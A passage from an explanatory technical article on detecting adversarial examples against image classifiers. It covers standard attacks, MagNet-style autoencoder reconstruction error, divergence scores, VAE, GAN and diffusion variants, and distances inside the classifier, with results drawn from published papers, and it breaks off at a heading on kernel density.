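# Statistical-Distance Detectors for Adversarial Examples

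## What is an adversarial example, and why might distance from ordinary data reveal it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The change can be too small for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly, altered them imperceptibly, and got the label "ostrich" for each one.

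One defense against adversarial examples is to retrain the classifier to resist them. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which accepts each input as benign or flags it as adversarial. Statistical-distance detectors decide by measuring how far the input is from benign data, meaning natural inputs that no attacker has altered.

### The classifier and its data

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels the input is a list of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue intensity for each of 1,024 pixels, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifiers here are neural networks, which pass those numbers through a series of layers, each computing a new list of numbers (activations) from the one before. The activations in the last hidden layer form the embedding. A final layer takes weighted sums of the embedding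 to produce the logits, one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the class with the largest probability is the predicted label. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Most attacks instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the predicted label is wrong.

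Four image collections supply nearly all the test data:

- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, showing ten kinds of object such as trucks and aeroplanes.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same format in 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has small colour images of digits from photographs of house numbers.

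The four datasets differ considerably in difficulty. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports 99.4% accuracy on MNIST with a standard network. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) reports 92% on CIFAR-10, 95% on SVHN and 68% on CIFAR-100, all with the same 34-layer network design. The CIFAR-100 classifier is therefore wrong about a third of the time even without an attacker. These ordinary mistakes do not count as adversarial examples, and Cohen and colleagues discarded the misclassified images before testing their detector.

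### Why a tiny change can flip a label

The direction of a perturbation (the change added to the original input) matters far more than its size. On one small MNIST network, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel to make the network misclassify every training image. Random noise of nearly twice that size, 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples using only a weighted sum. Suppose a unit in the network computes $w^\top x$, with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. An attacker who can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ increases the sum most by moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. For a 32 by 32 colour image, with $\varepsilon$ equal to 1/255, a single step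 on the usual 8-bit intensity scale, the sum moves by about $12m$, as much as switching twelve typical inputs from fully off to fully on. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and with weights of similar size the sum typically moves by only about $0.2m$. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, which is large for images.

How large a perturbation is depends on how one measures it. For a perturbation $\delta$ the usual family of measures is

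$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The L1 norm ($p=1$) adds up the absolute changes. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm, the limit as $p$ grows, is the single largest change. The L0 norm counts how many numbers changed at all, though some papers count pixels instead. Three perturbations of the same 3,072-number image show how far these can disagree:

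| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 numbers move by 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All 3,072 numbers move by 1/255 | 3,072 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

The perturbations in the top two rows are equally large under L2. The one in the last row is by far the smallest under L-infinity but the largest under L1. Each norm is a stand-in for what a person would notice, and there is no agreement on which is best, so calling a perturbation "small" means little without naming the norm.

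### The attacks

Cohen and colleagues tested their detector against six attacks that together cover all four norms, and most other work on distance detectors draws on the same list. Cohen's group generated the adversarial examples with cleverhans, a library of standard attack code. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, explain that such a library is useful because a good defence score may only mean that the tester implemented the attack badly.

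For detection, the most useful thing to know about an attack is when it stops. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, spends a fixed budget in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the input and moves every number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

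Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label. Every number moves by the full $\varepsilon$, even where a tenth of that would have been enough.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps. After each step it pulls the result back into the permitted region, an L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points inside the ball and found that the runs ended at very similar values of the loss. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better. An earlier version, the basic iterative method, is nearly the same procedure without the random start. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark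 attack. Like FGSM, PGD doesn't try to minimise the perturbation within the permitted region, so it usually keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest L2 change to an image that changes its label. If the classifier were linear, with two classes separated by the surface $f(x) = w^\top x + b = 0$, the smallest change that reached the surface would be the perpendicular step $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool approximates the network by a linear one at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the label changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 12% for FGSM at the smallest perturbation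 budget that fooled the network on 90% of images.

The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) also economises, but by direct optimisation. In the version that aims at a chosen wrong class $t$, it uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the vector of logits. The left-hand term keeps the perturbation small, and the other rewards a higher logit for the target class. A search over the constant $c$ finds a workable balance between them. The setting $\kappa$ is the confidence. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack has nothing to gain once the target class is barely ahead, whereas a larger $\kappa$ rewards a wider lead, usually at the price of a larger perturbation. One attack can therefore produce both examples that sit right at the boundary and examples that sit well past it, and a detection result against "CW" is hard to interpret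 without the value of $\kappa$.

The elastic-net attack (EAD) uses the CW loss and adds an L1 penalty to CW's L2 penalty. At each step, it resets any input value that has changed only slightly from the original, which tends to concentrate the perturbation in fewer places. If the L1 penalty is zero, EAD is the same as CW.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) falls between these two approaches. It ranks pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's score and lower the others, changes the best pair, and repeats until the target label appears or it reaches a cap on the number of changed pixels. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of pixels that works. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported a 97% success rate on MNIST while changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of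 784. Each of those pixels may change completely, so a perturbation that is small in L0 can be as large as possible in L-infinity.

### Off the manifold

A random list of 3,072 numbers, shown as a picture, looks like television static. The images people would photograph and label fill a tiny part of the space of possible lists. The manifold hypothesis holds that this part is a thin region of much lower dimension, called the data manifold, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional object in a three-dimensional room. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built a detector on this hypothesis, which they presented as something researchers "speculate". They inferred from it that benign inputs lie on the manifold and adversarial examples lie off it with high probability, a claim that every distance detector needs in some form.

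Even if benign data lie near a manifold, it does not follow that adversarial examples lie far from it. Meng and Chen partly build that claim into their definitions, since they count an input as adversarial only if the natural process behind the data would almost never generate it. Szegedy and colleagues also described adversarial examples in terms of rarity, as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. But an improbable input need not be a distant one. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.2 moves an image by only 0.2. If benign images already scatter around the manifold by more than that, distance in pixel space will be of little use for detecting the perturbation, which is the main reason small perturbations are hard to catch.

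The argument for looking inside the network is stronger because the label depends on the input only through the embedding. An attack that changes the label must therefore also change the embedding, however small the change in the pixels. This doesn't guarantee that the new embedding is unusual, since it could lie among ordinary embeddings of the wrong class, but it does mean that a detector can measure something the attacker has to change.

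Nobody can observe the manifold directly, so in practice a finite dataset stands in for it. This makes the phrase "statistical distance" ambiguous. It can mean a distance between two probability distributions, estimated by comparing a sample from each, or a distance from one input to a reference sample, such as the distance between an image's embedding and its nearest neighbours in the training set. Most detectors use the second kind because they have to classify inputs one at a time.

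Evidence that adversarial examples differ from benign data as a population does not show that anyone can spot a single one. Suppose an attack shifts some measurement by a fifth of its standard deviation. In one image, ordinary variation would hide the shift. Across 1,000 attacked images, the average would move by about six times its standard error, and a comparison of distributions would detect the change easily.

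### From a score to a decision

A detector computes a detection score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot lower either.

Meng and Chen set their detector's threshold using only benign data. They choose an acceptable false positive rate for the application, score a held-out set of benign images, and set the threshold to keep false positives within that rate. With 1,000 held-out images and a 1% limit, at most ten may score above the threshold. Because the procedure uses no adversarial examples, it doesn't measure how many of them the detector will catch.

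To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random adversarial example gets a higher suspicion score than a random benign input. For example, if four benign inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and four adversarial ones score 4, 5, 7 and 8, the adversarial input scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 87.5%. A threshold of 3.5 catches all four attacks but wrongly flags one of the four benign inputs, while a threshold of 6.5 flags no benign inputs but misses half the attacks. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and the shift of a fifth of the normal spread would give about 56% if the scores followed bell curves. Because the AUC averages over thresholds that no one would use in practice, a detector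 with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold chosen for actual use.

### What the attacker knows

All of these numbers also depend on what the attacker knew when producing the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge, all of which include access to the classifier. A zero-knowledge, or unaware, attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The other two are informed attackers. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and can search for an input that defeats both the classifier and the detector.

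Other papers use the terms black-box and white-box for these levels, but not consistently. Meng and Chen call an attacker white-box if they know the detector's parameters, and grey-box if they know everything except those parameters. Cohen and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the detection scheme and has the training data but lacks the detector's parameters, which roughly matches Meng and Chen's grey-box. The black-box attacker in Cohen and colleagues' paper, the default in their experiments, has the classifier's full parameters but does not know there is a detector.

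## How does an autoencoder's reconstruction error flag an input?

An autoencoder is a network that learns to encode an input and then reconstruct it. If it was trained only on benign images, it should reconstruct other kinds of images less accurately, so its reconstruction error can serve as a detection score. The error gives an estimate of an image's distance from the data manifold without requiring us to know where the manifold is. MagNet, Meng and Chen's detector, works this way, and most later detectors of this type change only one part of its design.

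### Computing the error and setting the threshold

An autoencoder has an encoder $e$, which turns the input into a hidden code, and a decoder $d$, which turns the code back into an image. The rebuilt image is $ae(x) = d(e(x))$. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to reduce the average squared difference between $x$ and $ae(x)$ over a set of benign images. It uses no adversarial examples and doesn't involve the classifier. For a new input, the detection score is the reconstruction error

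$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

Meng and Chen set the threshold using 5,000 held-out benign images, limiting false positives to 0.1% of them (five images) on MNIST and 0.5% (25 images) on CIFAR-10. At the 0.1% limit, a handful of unusual images determines the threshold, so the false positive rate on new data could plausibly be half or twice the intended one.

The choice of norm affects which mistakes count most. Suppose one rebuilt digit is off by 0.01 at each of its 784 pixels, while another is off by 0.5 at four pixels and perfect elsewhere. The L1 errors are 7.84 and 2, so the evenly spread mistake scores higher. The L2 errors are 0.28 and 1, which reverses the order. On MNIST, Meng and Chen ran one detector with each norm and flagged an input if either score was too high. On CIFAR-10 they used only L1.

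MagNet's autoencoders compress very little. The L1 autoencoder for MNIST reduces 784 pixels to a code of 588 numbers. The one for CIFAR-10 never lowers the resolution, and its hidden layers have three channels of 32 by 32, as many numbers as the image. The training procedure discourages the network from simply copying its input. Meng and Chen added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to the training images and trained the network to return the clean versions, which makes it a denoising autoencoder.

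### Comparing the classifier's outputs before and after

An adversarial example with a small reconstruction error gets past this detector. Meng and Chen noticed, however, that the classifier's output could change considerably between $x$ and $ae(x)$ even when the two images were nearly the same. Their second score measures that change. Let $P$ be the classifier's probabilities for $x$, $Q$ its probabilities for $ae(x)$, and $M$ the average of the two. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

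$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), when no class has a nonzero probability in both.

When one logit is far ahead of the rest, softmax gives its class a probability close to 1, and a large change in the logits may barely alter that probability. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax. A hypothetical example with three classes and two inputs illustrates the effect of $T$. The first input is an adversarial example that the classifier labels with great confidence, and reconstruction cuts the top logit's lead from 20 to 5. The second is a benign image close to a decision boundary, where the lead falls from 1 to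 0.3.

| Input | Logits for $x$ | Logits for $ae(x)$ | Divergence, $T=1$ | Divergence, $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, confident | 30, 10, 0 | 20, 15, 0 | 0.0023 | 0.047 |
| Benign, near a boundary | 11, 10, 0 | 10.5, 10.2, 0 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |

At $T=1$ the benign image has the higher score, so any threshold that catches the attack also flags the benign image. At $T=10$ the attack scores much higher. The label stays the same after reconstruction in either case, so a detector that only compared labels would miss the attack.

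On CIFAR-10, MagNet used two divergence detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40, because lower temperatures did better against low-confidence attacks and higher ones against high-confidence attacks. Each detector had a false positive limit of 1%. Meng and Chen did not use the divergence score on MNIST, where reconstruction error was enough.

### The reformer

MagNet also has a reformer. If no detector flags the input $x$, the reformer passes the reconstruction $ae(x)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. This is meant to move an image that is close to the manifold back onto it and remove the perturbation. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise instead, but noise moves both benign and adversarial images in arbitrary directions, while an autoencoder has learned something about where benign images lie.

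MagNet's published scores combine its detector with a reformer, which rebuilds images but doesn't flag them. *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for a reformer working alone, including an ordinary, non-quantum autoencoder. One of its classifiers was 81.2% accurate on benign images. FGSM with a budget of 0.05 cut this to 46.6%, and rebuilding the images first with the ordinary autoencoder brought it back to 73.0%. With a budget of 0.15, accuracy was 4.1% without the autoencoder and 49.0% with it. The autoencoder therefore recovered about 76% of the accuracy lost to the smaller perturbation and about 58% of that lost to the larger one.

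*Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) describes an "error amplification effect" in standard denoisers, in which any perturbation left after denoising grows as it passes through the classifier's upper layers. As a result, an image can look clean and still get the wrong label.

### The results in 2017

Meng and Chen tested ten attack settings on each dataset. The attackers knew everything about the classifier but nothing about MagNet's parameters. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy without MagNet, then with it.

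| Attack | MNIST setting | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 setting | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.005 | 96.8% → 100.0% | 0.025 | 46.0% → 99.9% |
| FGSM | 0.010 | 91.1% → 100.0% | 0.050 | 40.5% → 100.0% |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 0.005 | 95.2% → 100.0% | 0.010 | 28.6% → 96.0% |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 0.010 | 72.0% → 100.0% | 0.025 | 11.1% → 99.9% |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.5 | 86.7% → 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% → 76.3% |
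| Iterative, L2 | 1.0 | 76.6% → 100.0% | 0.50 | 6.6% → 83.3% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | n/a | 19.1% → 99.4% | n/a | 4.5% → 93.4% |
| CW, L2 | n/a | 0.0% → 99.5% | n/a | 0.0% → 93.7% |
| CW, L-infinity | n/a | 0.0% → 99.8% | n/a | 0.0% → 83.0% |
| CW, L0 | n/a | 0.0% → 92.0% | n/a | 0.0% → 77.5% |

In the accuracy figures with MagNet, an attacked image counts as a success if MagNet either flags it or labels it correctly. A benign image counts only if it gets the right label, so a false alarm is an error. A detector that flagged every input would score 100% on every attack in the table and 0% on benign images. This is how MagNet could score 99.9% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM and only 86.8% on benign ones.

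Many of the MNIST attacks were also weak. The undefended classifier still got at least 72% of the images right in six of the ten settings, and 96.8% with the smallest FGSM budget, so those results reveal little about the defense. The MNIST results for CW and DeepFool are more informative, as are the CIFAR-10 results, where no attack left the classifier more than 46% accurate. On CIFAR-10, MagNet did better against the larger budget in every pair of settings that differed only in budget. Its lowest score, 76.3%, was against the smaller of the two L2 budgets.

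The defense reduced accuracy on benign data from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen call the second reduction small, though it means about 40% more errors. The three CIFAR-10 detectors had a combined false alarm allowance of 2.5%, so false alarms probably don't explain the whole 3.8-point drop. The reformer probably also altered some images that the classifier would have got right, causing it to get them wrong. This explanation is consistent with a separate test, in which accuracy was between 88.7% and 89.3% with eight other autoencoders as reformers and no detectors.

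These results are historical, and attacks that took MagNet into account did far better against it. Researchers still use MagNet as a comparison for new detectors. For example, *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a new detector against six older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### When the error is a poor measure of distance

The simplest autoencoder is a linear one, and it shows what reconstruction error actually measures. A trained linear autoencoder projects every input onto a flat surface, so $ae(x) = Vx$ for a fixed projection matrix $V$. A benign image leaves a residual $r = x - Vx$, the detail that the autoencoder can't reproduce. When an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the difference between the input and its rebuilt version becomes

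$$(x+\delta) - V(x+\delta) = r + (\delta - V\delta)$$

Only the part of the perturbation that the autoencoder fails to copy affects the score, and it must be large enough relative to the residual $r$ to be noticed. Capacity is therefore hard to get right, because an autoencoder with too much copies the perturbation, leaving $\delta - V\delta$ close to zero, while one with too little has large residuals on benign images. For example, suppose the autoencoder doesn't copy any of a perturbation that has an L2 norm of 0.5 and is at right angles to the residual. If the residual has a length of 1, the error rises to 1.12, which a detector might notice. If the residual has a length of 5, the error rises only to 5.02, and the errors of benign images surely differ by more than that.

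*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors for vision transformers, classifiers that cut an image into square patches and work out how the patches relate to one another. One baseline was a MagNet-style denoising autoencoder, with reconstruction error as the score. Its AUC ranged from 50.1% to 65.1% across nine attacks, three datasets and two transformers. Large residuals seem to be the problem. The images had 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers each, and Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise that the autoencoder introduced when it rebuilt benign images of that size.

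Reconstruction error can also fail in a way that no choice of threshold would fix. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an input can be far from all the training data and still have a reconstruction error of zero. Suppose every benign point lies on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1). An autoencoder can store each point as one number, its position along the diagonal, and rebuild it perfectly. It will also rebuild (100, 100) perfectly. Any linear autoencoder has this problem, because it projects inputs onto a flat surface that extends forever, and points already on that surface don't change.

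Nonlinear networks can have the same problem. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and keeps copying its input. Sigmoid units level off at high and low inputs, which largely prevents this, but Bouman and Heskes found that a sigmoid autoencoder trained on two separate clusters could still have low error in a region between them.

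The same failure occurs on MNIST. An autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers, reconstructed one artificial image with an error of 0.014, though the image resembled none of these digits. The lowest error on any benign image was 8.47. The small code matters because other researchers had blamed such failures on an "identical shortcut", in which an autoencoder with too much capacity learns to copy its input, and had proposed a smaller code as the fix.

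The MNIST result doesn't directly show that the detector is weak against small perturbations, because Bouman and Heskes made the image by decoding a point from the autoencoder's code space. They had no original image to stay close to and no classifier to fool. Whether the failure occurred also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes changed from one pass through the training data to the next. This variability may be more worrying for anyone deploying such a detector, since an autoencoder can perform well in tests and still fail this way in regions nobody has checked.

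### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an input as a bell curve over possible codes, with a mean and a variance for each number in the code. Its training loss adds a penalty for codes that stray from a standard bell curve:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

This restricts the code without having to shrink it, which should make it harder to copy the whole input. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses a VAE in this way as a reformer for a classifier that picks the direction of a radio beam, with $\alpha$ much larger than $\beta$. Unlike MagNet's autoencoder, this VAE receives adversarial examples during training and learns to output the clean originals, so the design loses MagNet's independence from particular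 attacks.

The penalty tends to make rebuilt images blurry, and blur can reverse the detection score, so that damaged images look more normal than clean ones. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) measured how well several autoencoders rebuilt clean and degraded photographs, using PSNR, a decibel scale on which higher values mean smaller errors. The VAE reached 27.59 dB on clean images and 37.01 dB on heavily blurred ones, which means its squared error was almost nine times lower on the blurred images. As a result, the AUC fell below 50%. Blur is not an adversarial perturbation, but the result shows that reconstruction error partly measures how much fine detail an image has.

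It is also unclear how to choose among several trained VAEs, because the one with the lowest error on benign data may not be the best detector. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* that VAEs with more constrained codes rebuilt images worse but detected anomalies better. A detector can also use the code itself as evidence. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) combines the reconstruction error with the shift in the code. It defends against an attack that moves through a VAE's code space, so measuring the shift makes sense there, but an ordinary pixel attack might not shift the code.

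### Where the error falls

A single total error for the whole image barely distinguishes error spread thinly across it from error concentrated in one corner. *AutoDetect* (2025), a detector for adversarial patches in photographs, divides the image into equal areas, computes the mean error in each, and compares the highest with a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the area errors of benign images. The percentile has to be very high because a single area above the threshold is enough to flag the image. If an image had 100 independent areas and the threshold were the 99th percentile, 63% of benign images would be flagged.

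*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to network traffic, which it represents as images. The attack can alter only the columns that encode packet timing, so the score is the fraction of the total reconstruction error that falls in those columns. Traffic that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly in every column has a high total error, but the fraction in the timing columns is ordinary. The method requires knowing in advance which columns an attacker can alter.

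Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, don't assume a location. They run 7,000 benign images through an autoencoder and record how strongly each unit responds. For a new image, each unit gets a p-value, roughly the share of benign images that activated it at least as strongly. The method then looks for the group of units whose p-values are most surprising as a set. Trying every group would be impossible, but sorting the p-values makes it unnecessary, and the score becomes

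$$\max_k \; k \ln\frac{1}{p_{(k)}}$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value. For a benign image with 1,000 units and evenly spread p-values, the maximum is about 370. If an attack pushes 300 of the units below 0.05, where chance would put 50, the score is at least 900, even if no single unit looks extreme.

The same scan also works on the reconstruction errors of individual pixels. Cintas and colleagues compared both versions with the plain average error, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale clothing pictures in the same format. The figures are AUCs for FGSM with a budget of 0.01:

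| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reconstruction error | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| Scan of pixel errors | 98.3% | 67.2% |
| Scan of first-layer activations | 100% | 97.4% |

The MNIST results probably overstate how well the method works, because MNIST backgrounds are plain black and even a change of 0.01 there is abnormal. On CIFAR-10, the activation scan had an AUC of 75.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.10, about 25 steps on the 8-bit intensity scale, and reached 97.1% only at 0.20.

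Cintas and colleagues suspect that the pixel scan did worse on Fashion-MNIST because the autoencoder was worse, with a loss of 0.284 compared with 0.095 on MNIST. This would fit the argument about large residuals. But part of the gap in loss may come from the images rather than the autoencoder. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which stays above zero even for a perfect copy if the image has grey pixels, and clothing pictures have many more of those than digits do.

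Only the layers near the input were useful for detection. On Fashion-MNIST, the AUC for the same FGSM attack fell from 97.4% in the first convolutional layer to 53.0% in the next. By the middle of the network, adversarial and benign images produced nearly the same activations. An autoencoder that removes a perturbation early works well as a reformer, but its deeper layers then contain little evidence of the attack for a detector to use.

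### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator, which turns random codes into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Defense-GAN rebuilds an input by searching for the code whose generated image is closest to it. It can return only images that the generator can make, which should keep it from copying a perturbation but also limits the benign detail it can copy. In Cintas and colleagues' comparison, its reconstruction error had an AUC of 99.8% on MNIST with an FGSM budget of 0.25, but only 23.4% with a budget of 0.01. An AUC so far below 50% means that the attacked images usually had smaller errors than the benign ones. The test kept only images whose predicted label the attack had changed, and these may have been easier to rebuild even before the attack. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 41.0% with a budget of 0.10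 and only 50.3% with a budget of 0.30.

A GAN can detect adversarial examples much better with a different score. Sun and colleagues used a GAN to rebuild images for their vision transformers. Instead of Defense-GAN's pixel error, they computed the divergence between the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt images, at a temperature of 10. On CIFAR-10, with the transformer that uses 16-pixel patches, the AUC was 99.3% against CW, 98.5% against PGD and 75.9% against FGSM. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Cintas and colleagues because the classifiers and attack settings differ, but they suggest that detection can be good even when pixel reconstruction is poor.

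The discriminator can also detect attacks without reconstructing the image. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) trains one to sort images into a clean class and five classes of attack, then adds measures of how unstable the classifier's prediction is when the image changes slightly. It has an AUC of 92.1% on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64 by 64 colour photographs in 200 classes. AEGIS trains and tests on the same five kinds of attack, so the score doesn't show how well it would detect a new kind. MagNet was trained only on benign images to try to avoid this uncertainty.

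Diffusion models have mostly been used as reformers. They add noise to an image and take it out step by step with a trained network, which should also remove the perturbation. Sun and colleagues left them out of their comparison because rebuilding one image can take hundreds of steps. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that a diffusion model pulls an unfamiliar image towards its training data, and the result may not suit the classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which robustness fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled for the randomness in the process.

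*MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation by running diffusion only on images that a detector has flagged. The detector is a masked autoencoder, which learns to predict hidden patches of an image from the rest. On Br35H, a set of 3,000 brain scans with and without tumours, the system was 87.33% accurate under a PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.015, compared with 49.50% for a rival defense. On unattacked scans, the system was 97.67% accurate and the rival was 98.33% accurate.

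It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the detector. MedFedPure flags a fixed share of each dataset, the 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 18% of Br35H images with the largest reconstruction errors. If it ranks attacked test images against each other, the diffusion step processes only 5% of them on CIFAR-10. If the cut-off comes from benign images, the detector wrongly flags 18% of benign brain scans. Karami and colleagues report no AUC or detection rate that would resolve this.

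### Masked autoencoders and the choice of comparison

*ViTGuard*, by Sun and colleagues, also uses a masked autoencoder. It hides a random half of the patches, predicts them from the visible half and returns the image with the predictions filled in. It can't copy the perturbation in a hidden patch, because that patch never reaches the encoder. As with capacity, there is a trade-off in how much to mask. Hiding fewer patches leaves more of the perturbation in place, while hiding more makes benign images harder to rebuild. Of the three ratios they tried, 50% was usually the best or close to it. Rebuilding an image took 2.4 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.2 for the classifier.

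They then kept the rebuilt images the same and varied only what the detector compared. Besides pixel error and output divergence, they used two quantities from inside the transformer: its attention, meaning how much weight it gives to each patch, and its classification token, the vector from which it computes the label. For each of these the score is the L2 distance between the values for the original image and for the rebuilt one. The AUCs are for Tiny ImageNet:

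| Attack | Pixel error | Output divergence, $T=10$ | Attention | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 89.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| CW | 62.7% | 94.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| SGM (made on another network) | 87.6% | 72.4% | 90.9% | 96.3% |
| TR (made on another network) | 92.5% | 84.3% | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| Patch-Fool (alters four patches) | 66.8% | 82.8% | 99.4% | 78.0% |

Pixel error is weakest against CW, which keeps its perturbation small. The divergence score does far better there, as Meng and Chen would have predicted, but it does worse than pixel error against SGM and TR, which attack by way of a different network. The classification token gives the best result against every attack except Patch-Fool, which is designed to disrupt attention and is caught by the attention score. Sun and colleagues needed some adversarial examples to get these numbers, since they chose which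 transformer layer to read by its AUC against FGSM.

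## How is distance measured inside the classifier?

Sun and colleagues got most of their best results by comparing vectors from inside the classifier, but they needed an autoencoder to supply a second image for the comparison. Other detectors don't need a second image because they measure how far a new input's activations in the classifier lie from those recorded for benign training images.

Distance is more informative in a hidden layer than in pixel space because training pulls the hidden-layer embeddings of same-class images together. Two photographs of trucks can differ at nearly every pixel and still have similar embeddings. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee, Lee and colleagues plotted the embeddings of CIFAR-10 test images from a 34-layer network and found ten clearly separated clusters, one per class.

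An attack's small perturbation also grows as it moves through the network because each layer magnifies it, as Papernot and McDaniel (2018) explain in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. If each of ten layers enlarged it by 50%, it would end up about 58 times as large. At some point the image's activations begin to resemble those of the wrong class more than those of its true class, and a detector can look for signs of this change.

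### Kernel density

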